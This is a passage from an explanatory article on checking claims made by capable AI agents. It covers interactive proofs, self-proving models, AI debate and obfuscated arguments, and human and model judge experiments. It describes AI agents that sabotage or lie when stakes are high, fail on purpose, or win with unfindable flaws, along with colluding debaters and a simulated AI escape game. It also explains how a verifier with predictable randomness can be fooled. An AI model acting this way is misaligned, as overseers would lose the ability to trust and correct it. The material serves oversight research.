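Researchers differ in how settled they consider the refutation. Strassle and Subercaseaux treat it as established, as do Brunner, Demaine and colleagues in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), who point out that a slightly weaker hypothesis remains plausible. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) more cautiously describes preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis, and Guan and colleagues describe the results as still under review. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a computer check in Lean confirmed a time bound slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper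 but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The check makes a mistake in the reasoning unlikely, provided the Lean statement correctly expresses the claim. Two of the researchers who formulated the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the three wrote that their involvement should not count as certification.

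The refutation does not by itself break succinct arguments, which rely on the difficulty of other problems. In a further, more relevant preprint from October, Guan and colleagues report that, if the refutations hold, there is a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. Some succinct arguments depend on that problem being hard, while others need only hash functions. Even a subexponential algorithm may still be too slow to solve the problem at the sizes in use today.

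In early December, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. A US official said the warning was about a different discovery from the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In those findings, a Claude model devised a quantum algorithm for attacking lattice cryptography, a likely replacement for today's methods. Independent cryptographers judged the algorithm less efficient than existing attacks and said it would need computation on a "galactic" scale, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge*. The NSA and two other agencies also said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, CBS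 News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

None of these reports describes a way to make a succinct argument accept a false claim. The undisclosed discovery is harder to assess, because the agencies have not said which systems it affects. The evidence for a cryptographic assumption is mostly that many capable people have tried and failed to break it. That evidence is weaker when the agent is more capable than those people, and such an agent might not publish what it found. Sum-check does not have this weakness, because two different lines meet at no more than one point, whatever the prover has discovered.

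Guan and colleagues propose a way to avoid the hash functions when the prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls. The verifier saves the model's state once the model has prepared its long document, asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks the next. The model cannot adapt its second answer to the first question, because the restored state contains no record of that question. This is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms, and they prove that any proof system with several isolated provers can be converted into one with a single rewound prover without any loss of soundness.

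This guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can save information anywhere the verifier does not restore. An agent with internet or shared-disk access would have to lose that access during the proof. In an experiment that applied rewinding to Flock's underlying proof, the new prover ran about twice as fast as Flock's own, partly because it didn't have to compute the hashes.

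### Why the prover's motives don't matter

Soundness removes the need to trust the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) formally defines completeness for one particular prover, the honest one, and soundness for every possible prover, including one that hates the verifier, one that a supplier pays to mislead it, and one that has studied the protocol for years. Nobody has to find out which kind of prover the verifier faces, because the guarantee comes entirely from what the verifier does.

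The guarantee also applies to each claim separately. An agent that sabotages one important job can often get past a check that catches 30 per cent of bad work. With 20 rounds of the graph protocol, an agent that has been honest for years and lies once, when the stakes are highest, still has only a one in a million chance of success. The verifier can safely ignore the agent's record, because a good record doesn't improve those odds.

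For claims of this kind, soundness protects the principal from believing something false even when the agent is disloyal. A loyal agent is still more useful, because a disloyal one can refuse to prove a true claim or fail on purpose, so a failed proof does not show that the claim is false. For a question in PSPACE, the principal can ask for a proof of whichever answer is right, "yes" or "no". If the agent proves neither, the principal learns that it is unable or unwilling to help.

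### What the guarantee costs

The statement has to be formal. At the end of sum-check, the verifier computes g(7, 5) itself, which it can do only because it has the formula for g. Chen and colleagues observe that the classical theorems assume a computation with a precise mathematical definition. Their example of a task without one is a model that drafts a long legal contract, where human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. The theorems do not apply to a computation that has to consult such judgments.

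The verifier also has to run the protocol correctly, and small mistakes can remove all the protection. Suppose the verifier in the sum-check example always uses 7 as its first "random" point, and the prover knows this. To claim the false total of 17, the prover sends the line 35X + 92. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 are 92 and 26, which add up to 17. At 7 its value is 34, the same as the true line's. The prover can answer honestly from there, and the verifier will accept the false total every time, up from less than 2 per cent of the time, even though it calculates everything correctly.

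Few principals would do this arithmetic themselves. Most would use a program, so the guarantee would depend on the program, the computer it runs on and its source of random numbers. If the agent's supplier also provides all three, the principal is back to trusting the supplier. But the program can be far smaller than the agent, and the principal can get it from someone else. It is also worth examining carefully because one program can check many claims.

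Finally, the protocol checks only the claim the prover states. The homeowner's insurance agent could prove that it had calculated the price of its recommended policy correctly without mentioning the cheaper one. A sound proof of one statement also doesn't show what else the agent did while preparing it.

### Self-proving models

The prover in these theorems is an abstract machine, and nothing guarantees that a trained AI model can do what this machine does. The work closest to the theorems is by Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum, who introduced self-proving models in 2024. These models give an answer and then prove it correct to a verifier through an interactive proof. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that people design in advance, and only the prover learns.

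A model can give the greatest common divisor of two numbers along with a proof that the verifier can check. For 210 and 45, it might answer 15 and add the equation 5 × 45 − 1 × 210 = 15. The verifier checks that 15 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any number that divides both 45 and 210 must also divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 15. This shows that no common divisor is larger than 15, so the verifier doesn't have to search for one.

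A model's accuracy is usually an average. If a model is right 96 per cent of the time, a user with one answer cannot tell whether it is among the other 4 per cent. A self-proving model, by contrast, has soundness of the standard kind, as Chen and colleagues note, so no model can get a wrong answer accepted except with a small probability. Only completeness is weaker, because the model has to produce correct answers and acceptable proofs only for most questions of the sort it is likely to meet. If training goes badly, the user gets fewer accepted answers, but those answers are just as reliable.

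A model trained against an ordinary checker with a 1 per cent error rate may learn to exploit the errors. Training against a sound verifier like this one avoids that problem. The model can satisfy it reliably only by giving correct answers, because no strategy gets wrong answers accepted more than a tiny fraction of the time.

Amit and colleagues' approach applies only to questions for which people already know an interactive proof. Many questions people ask AI systems have no known interactive proof, such as whether a program does what a customer described in ordinary English. Hammond and Adam-Day study such a case, where turning the description into a formal specification is impractical. They make the verifier a neural network too, and let it learn from labelled examples how to question the prover. They expect this to scale better to real systems than hand-designed protocols.

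The change gives up the guarantee that made the prover's motives irrelevant. Researchers can measure how often a learned verifier makes mistakes on the examples they have, against the provers they have trained, but a finite set of examples cannot establish a low worst-case error rate across all inputs and provers. A verifier that no prover fooled during training may therefore still accept a false claim from a stronger one. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that an earlier training game of this type can reach a stable outcome in which the verifier has done the best it can but the result is not a valid proof system.

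## What happens when the standard of correctness is human judgment?

Hammond and Adam-Day handle tasks without a formal specification by training the verifier on examples. Alternatively, the verifier can be a fixed algorithm that queries a person, whose answers count as correct by definition. It must then use few queries, because the principal hoped to save the person's time.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports, for each law on a list, whether the company broke it. A legal expert could read everything and settle each answer, but doing so for every report would cost too much. The goal is for the verifier to catch a false report by asking the expert only a few short questions.

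### A person as an oracle

Theorists model the expert as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can look into. It returns 0 or 1 for each question and always gives the same answer to the same question, though real experts are less consistent. The model makes no assumption about how the expert decides, which suits the problem because nobody can write a person's judgment down as a formula. An oracle can also represent other things a computation might consult, such as the web or a laboratory test.

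The task becomes an ordinary computation that sometimes calls the oracle. A program for the company's records might have the expert judge whether each document is evidence of each offence, then combine those judgments by a formal written rule.

Sum-check fails on such a computation at its last step. In the worked example, the verifier finished by calculating g(7, 5), although the original sum used only the values 0 and 1. Suppose g(x, y) is an expert's verdict on one of four clauses in a contract, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", and x and y, each 0 or 1, identify the clause. The expert can judge clause (0, 1), but the contract has no clause (7, 5).

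A mathematician could still define a value at the random point (7, 5), because exactly one formula matches the four verdicts without raising either variable to a power above one. If the expert accepts every clause except (0, 1), the formula is 1 − y + xy, and its value is 31. If the expert also rejects clause (1, 1), the formula becomes 1 − y, and its value is −4, or 97 modulo 101. The verifier therefore needs all four verdicts to find the value. With 60 variables it would need more than a billion billion verdicts, which is the work that sum-check was supposed to avoid.

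No protocol can fully fix this. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it does not hold for every oracle we might let all parties query. If we choose an oracle's answers at random, then with probability 1 the oracle version of PSPACE contains questions whose answers no single prover can prove to a fast verifier.

Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), concluded that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues start from this conclusion, which Irving offers as a heuristic for cases where something like a person does the checking. Where people have a formal test, as with self-proving models, techniques that don't relativise can still be used. Irving also regards relativising as necessary but not sufficient, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the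 machine's.

Some oracles do have values at the extra points. For example, anyone with a copy of a database can turn it into a polynomial and calculate its value anywhere. Chen and colleagues give a protocol in which the verifier queries such an oracle only once, but nobody can turn a person's judgment into a polynomial in this way.

### Adding a second prover

In 2018, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge and each is rewarded only for winning. In the version that theorists study, the judge needs to examine only the point where the argument ends.

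Suppose one debater claims that the company broke a law and has no valid defence. Spelled out, the claim is that there is a law such that, for every defence the company could raise, there is a document that defeats it. The debate runs as follows:

1. The first debater names a law.
2. The rival names a defence.
3. The first debater names a document.
4. The expert decides whether that document defeats that defence.

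100 laws, 50 defences and 1,000 documents make five million combinations, and the expert considers only one. If the claim is true, the first debater can pick a law for which it can answer every defence with a document, so it wins whatever the rival does. If the claim is false, every law has at least one defence that no document defeats, and the rival wins by naming it.

Each "there is" in the claim corresponds to a move by the first debater, and each "for every" to a move by the rival. Any question in PSPACE can take this alternating form, so a fast judge can settle it by watching two perfect debaters. A computer with limited memory can also work out who wins any such debate, as it can for conversations with a single prover. Debate can therefore settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, which theorists write as DEBATE = PSPACE.

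This argument doesn't depend on how the final judgment is made, so it also holds when that judgment comes from an oracle. The debaters discuss only real laws, defences and documents, whereas sum-check requires evaluating points that don't correspond to any real case. Adding a second prover therefore makes it possible to do for claims that rest on human judgment what a single prover can do for formal claims.

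A judge can check more claims if competing provers can question each other. In cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, a debater can ask its rival a series of questions, and the rival must answer each one without seeing its earlier answers. The rival can stay consistent only by settling its whole position in advance. This lets the judge check some claims with exponentially long certificates, and the result also relativises.

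But debate loses the strongest feature of interactive proofs, soundness against every prover. According to Chen and colleagues, it instead assumes that the two systems have proper incentives to oppose each other, that they have equal computational ability, and that one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that the truthfulness assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

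The judge can therefore handle one dishonest debater but not two. In the example, a rival that is too weak, or that gains from the same outcome, might raise a poor defence and leave out a good one. The expert would correctly decide that the document defeats the poor defence, and the false claim would win. This is a particular concern for a principal whose two debaters come from the same supplier.

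### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorem also allows the debaters unlimited computing power, which they may need to find the best move in a long debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this with doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters run in polynomial time and the verifier needs only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim.

A truthful rival system can save a human judge time. Suppose one system writes out a 10,000-step analysis using a method agreed on beforehand, and 2,000 of the steps require human judgment. The rival carries out the same analysis and identifies the first step where the two versions differ. Because they agree on every earlier step, the judge can settle the dispute by examining only that step.

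This works only if the rival can locate the error. It can here because the method fixed every step in advance. When a debater can choose its own line of argument, the rival may have nothing to compare that argument with.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI, where she tested debate with humans in every role. As he describes it in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she could not fix.

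The winning tactic was to present a complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error neither debater could locate. The honest debater might be fairly sure that something was wrong but unable to say where. The liar could then reply that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it. The judge was left with a plausible argument and no specific objection to it.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In an artificial example, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two different 1,000-digit primes is itself prime. The debater supports this with a million smaller claims, each that no number in a certain range divides the product. Together the ranges cover every possible divisor from 2 up to the product's square root, so exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters know that the product is not prime, because fast tests can establish this without finding the factors.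 But neither knows which range contains the smaller prime, so an honest debater who challenged a range at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

In this case the honest debater could explain the fast test instead. The problem is more serious when the truth has no short explanation that the judge can follow. On a hard question, honest and dishonest arguments may both be long and have no flaw that anyone can find. Rejecting all such arguments would stop liars from winning with them, but honest debaters would also lose some cases in which they are right.

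Irving thinks the problem affects every method of scalable oversight, including those in which a model breaks a question into easier parts or criticises its own answers. All of them rely on models to supply evidence against a wrong answer. For some claims, a model may be much better at finding evidence in favour than evidence against, and if its training rewards it for being convincing, it will learn to make those claims.

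### Replacing the rival with an estimator

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, as before. The second system, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true and does not have to refute any of them. The prover then chooses which claim to argue further, until the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge.

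The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the prime-number example, it could rate each of the million claims as 99.9999 per cent likely to be true. The prover cannot show that any estimate is badly wrong without knowing where the factor is. But at those odds, one of the million claims would be false on average, so the estimates give no good reason to believe that all the claims are true.

By the theorem, the prover's claims are correct most of the time once both systems have settled into their best strategies. The conditions are demanding, as AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* makes clear. The argument has to be stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much. The prime-number argument is unstable because a single false part ruins it. An honest argument that depends on a million parts all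 being true is unstable for the same reason, so the theorem does not apply to it either.

The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that depends on the shape of the argument. The prover must estimate probabilities accurately to decide where to take the argument next. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, which AISI suspects is unavoidable without further assumptions.

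Supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, because losing one piece does little damage. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent, and an AI system could offer ten findings that all go back to the same source. AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, if a system misreads the question at the start, everything that follows may be useless. The theorems assume that everyone knows where such points are, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

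Systematic human error is a further difficulty, because asking more judges will not average out a bias they share. A capable prover could also steer the argument towards questions that people tend to get wrong. AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in at least some way.

### One prover and a spot check

Because a truthful rival is a strong assumption, some researchers have gone back to a single prover. However, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no proof system lets a verifier efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle, even if cheating provers have limited computing power.

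Chen and colleagues attribute the result to computations that depend on every answer being right. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if the expert accepts all 10,000 of its passages. One passage is bad, but a dishonest prover reports that the expert accepts them all. If the verifier asks the expert about 100 passages at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the bad one. In a debate, a truthful rival would identify the bad passage for the verifier.

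Chen and colleagues therefore limit themselves to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A prover that wants to pass off a false result then has to lie about many answers, and the verifier can catch it with a spot check. The basic method has four steps:

1. The prover commits to a list of all the answers the expert would give.
2. It proves that the computation produces the claimed result when it uses the answers on the list. This no longer involves the oracle, so the ordinary proof methods work.
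3. The verifier chooses some entries at random and puts the same questions to the expert.
4. The verifier rejects the result if any of the expert's answers differs from the list.

Suppose a false result requires more than 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong. A check of one random answer then misses the wrong ones with probability below 0.95, and 60 independent checks all miss them with probability below 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. With 270 checks, the probability falls below one in a million. These bounds are the same whether there are a thousand answers or a billion.

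As in succinct arguments, the prover must commit to the list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues offer two main ways to enforce this for computations whose later questions depend on earlier answers. One uses checksums, short summaries of the list, and works even against provers with unlimited computing power. But the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation, and the verifier must make more spot checks when there are more layers of dependent questions. The other uses hash functions and requires far less work from the verifier, but it is secure only if the prover cannot break the hash.

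They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers does not mean much. Where a computation is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

This is convincing for broad judgments, such as whether most of a company's customer complaints are justified. It helps much less when a single item can decide the outcome. Suppose five people judge each of the 10,000 passages in the contract, and the majority decides. Three wrong answers out of 50,000 are enough to hide one bad passage. The verifier would have to recheck about 31,600 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those three. The same problem arises when choosing the cheapest suitable policy from the homeowner's 400 offers. One wrong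 answer about the $1,150 policy changes the result, and 60 random checks would include that policy only 15 per cent of the time.

The prover also needs the expert's answers. In the theory, it can query the oracle without limit, but asking the expert every question would save no human effort, so a practical system would have to predict most of the answers. An honest system that predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of passing 60 checks. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to keep the same protection against lies.

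*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an approach in which the expert digitally signs each answer and the prover shows that every answer it used has a valid signature. A physician could sign judgments about a patient's records, and a laboratory could sign its test results. The approach needs neither a truthful rival nor a robust computation, so it would work even for the contract with one bad passage. It relies on the expert to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret, and on the security of hash functions. The expert also has to answer every question once, so the method saves effort for the principal but not for the expert.

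### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues hold the prover to its list by restoring its saved state before each question. This gives the same kind of protection as Chen and colleagues' checksum version, with less work.

They tested the method with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier predicts which handwritten digit an image shows from six of its pixels, and it is right for 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel selections. The computation queries it on many such selections from one image and outputs whether a majority of the predictions match a proposed digit. They used 50 images and increased the number of queries from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

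The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the figure stayed between 74 and 80 as the computations grew. At the largest size, it made 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation. So few were enough because a false result would typically have required about 31 per cent of the answers to be wrong, and the chance that 77 checks would all miss that many errors is around one in two trillion. If 5 per cent of answers being wrong had been enough to make the result false, the same protection would have required 555 checks.

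The savings in computing time were smaller. The verifier was slower than running the computation directly until there were about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation. However, each question in this test was answered by a quick look-up in a table. If an expert needed ten minutes to answer each one, 76 questions would take less than 13 hours, and 67 million would take more than a thousand years.

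Guan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They chose images for which the majority was fairly clear, and no people took part. They point out that the verifier could have estimated this majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses itself. A prover becomes necessary when the computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next. They have not yet tested such a case.

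### When the person checking makes mistakes

In all these protocols, the person's answers define what is correct, so the person cannot be wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, and the person is the verifier, who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly.

The person questions the model one detail at a time. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. They reject it as soon as a check fails, or when they run out of rounds. For each check, the protocol requires the probability that a false claim passes and the probability that the person makes a mistake. Given these, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often the person accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model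 uses, and a minimum chance that the person accepts a true one.

More checks catch more false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check half the time, the person gets 2 per cent of checks wrong, and the model answers every question adequately. A false claim then has at most a 52 per cent chance of passing each check, and a true claim has at least a 98 per cent chance.

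| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 0.53% | 85.1% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 81.7% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 66.8% |

If the person wants to accept at most 1 per cent of false claims and at least 85 per cent of true ones, these limits guarantee both only with exactly eight checks. If the person's error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, no number of checks guarantees both. The real trade-off may be worse, because a person with a fixed amount of time has less time for each check as the number grows, and also gets tired.

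Splitting a long review into small checks can still help, because people make fewer mistakes on easy tasks. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. They assumed the difficulty of each task in this example rather than measuring it with people.

The guarantee also depends on each check having a known chance of exposing a false claim. In the conference schedule example, the organiser checks one requirement at random. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict. The organiser would need 598 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Over that many checks, an organiser who gets 1 per cent of them wrong would accept a perfect schedule only about 0.2 per cent of the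 time. Checking all 200 requirements once would be quicker and more reliable.

### What the principal needs to know and control

Even with a reliable expert and a robust computation, the verifier needs a description of the computation. Guan and colleagues' verifier generally has to read the whole description once, but it can then reuse its notes for any number of inputs. It can't skip parts of the description unless the computation has a regular pattern, because changing a single step can change the result.

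For many requests to an agent, nobody has such a description. A homeowner can judge whether a particular policy covers flooding, but may be unable to write down how to combine their judgments about cover, price and service into a choice. The agent's neural network could serve as the computation if the supplier were willing to disclose it. But the proof would then show only that this network produced this recommendation, and the network might be biased towards the supplier.

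Rewinding also requires control of the machine the agent runs on. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have that control, but the homeowner's agent runs on the supplier's computers, so the homeowner cannot save and restore its state. Opening a new conversation for each question doesn't give the same guarantee, because the supplier could keep a record that links the conversations. An independent company could run the agent instead, but the homeowner would have to trust that company. The homeowner could also use the version with hash functions, which works remotely but relies on the agent being unable to break them.

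Irving, who has since left AISI and co-founded the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments. He thinks there is a good chance that every current method of scalable oversight will run into them once AI systems pass the level that people can reliably supervise. He takes little comfort from not having seen the problem yet in today's systems. Current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, he says, whereas humans can argue through dozens or hundreds of points, so experiments with these models cannot show what far more capable debaters would do.

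He still considers scalable oversight part of the most promising approach, along with research on how models learn and how their characters form. Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the theoretical work, partly because people can check proofs.

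## How well have weak judges checked strong models in practice?

The theorems about debate assume ideal debaters and a judge whose answers count as correct by definition. Experimenters use real people and language models, both of which can miss good arguments and accept bad ones. They compare how often a judge reaches the right answer with and without a debate.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The judge is in a similar position to a person with one AI adviser.

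### Judges who had not read the passage

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on hard reading-comprehension questions about a passage they could not read. Two people who could read it argued for opposing answers and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time.

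Michael and colleagues found that human experts made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate than less skilled AI experts did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar result from a 2024 experiment with language models, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were right less often. A person who relies on one adviser could therefore do worse as the adviser becomes more capable, if the adviser sometimes argues for the wrong answer.

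In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the passage from the judge, but used language models as the debaters. They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

In these experiments, the judge's main handicap was not being able to read the passage. A quotation from it works much like a certificate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that some of the gain came from showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see, rather than from helping them reason about it.

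That could still help the homeowner who chose the $1,240 insurance policy. A second agent that had seen the same 400 offers and was rewarded for proving the first one wrong would have presented the $1,150 quote. But we can learn little from the results about a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

### A baseline that is easy to beat

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy. But it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

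Consultancy is a weak baseline because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50 per cent of the time, however good the consultant is. If the consultant could choose which answer to argue for and chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, the same judge would be right 90 per cent of the time.

The 2024 study therefore also tested "open" versions, in which the system chooses which answer to defend. Judges followed the system's choice less often in open debate than in open consultancy, so they did slightly worse when it had chosen correctly but were less likely to endorse its wrong answers. That trade is worth accepting for someone who worries that a capable agent may be working against them.

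### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues ran a cleaner test in 2026, in which the judge could see the whole problem and the strong model never had to defend an answer it believed was false. The strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

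The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct solutions and on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score, debate against consultancy |
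|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the first row, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

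In all five pairings, including where debate did not help, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems, but judged solutions correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time.

Success also required a critic that was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and a judge that tested the criticism instead of just summarising it. The judge gpt-oss-20B did not meet the second requirement. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of those reached without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those reached with one. The judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself.

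A single criticism provided the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument almost never changed the verdict. On the programming tasks, two consultants still helped less than a debate, so the gain did not come just from more computing power.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The critic was also free to give its own assessment, and nobody had trained either role to deceive. The results support using an honest critic to catch unintentional mistakes, but they don't show what happens when the critic and the proposer both try to get the judge to approve a bad answer.

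*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of attacking each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. Weak judges may find a worked-out agreement easier to check than a sophisticated argument, but the format removes the opposition that debate relies on.

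### People judging a capable model

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debaters then argued about a narrower question, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between the two answers before and after reading the debate.

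With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, was 0.028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is encouraging because the judges were people, no passage was hidden from them, and many had started out wrong. But 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is also weaker than the two before-and-after results suggest. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

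Combining judges helped somewhat. When the researchers grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Confidence was informative by itself. Judges who reported at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 28 per cent of the sample, so a principal who acted only on such judgments would have to leave most questions undecided.

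Language models did less well as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this fall was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), is more favourable to model judges. After debates about disputed factual claims, people were right 70.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4o did about as well, and models that imitated human personas did better.

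Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8 per cent of the time. The difference between the two kinds of panel was not statistically significant with three judges but was clear with seven. If a principal asks several copies of one model for a second opinion, their agreement may therefore reflect conformity more than evidence.

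### How success changes as the gap grows

Most of these studies test a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes with the size of the gap. They had models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and rated both sides on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

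1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer who is 400 points behind in a game therefore wins once in eleven attempts. A 400-point gap in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect, because general ability translates into skill differently in each game. For a general gap of that size, the researchers calculated that oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in detecting malicious code, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape.

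Debate looks much better than the others, but a debate judge chooses between two opposing sides, so guessing would be right about half the time. The more hopeful result is that judges improved with general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat because each debater's skill works against the other's. Like the theorems, this result depends on the debaters opposing each other.

These percentages already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model could check one slightly stronger than itself, which would then check the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps worked 90 per cent of the time, the chain would work only 59 per cent of the time.

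### Training a model to write for a weak checker

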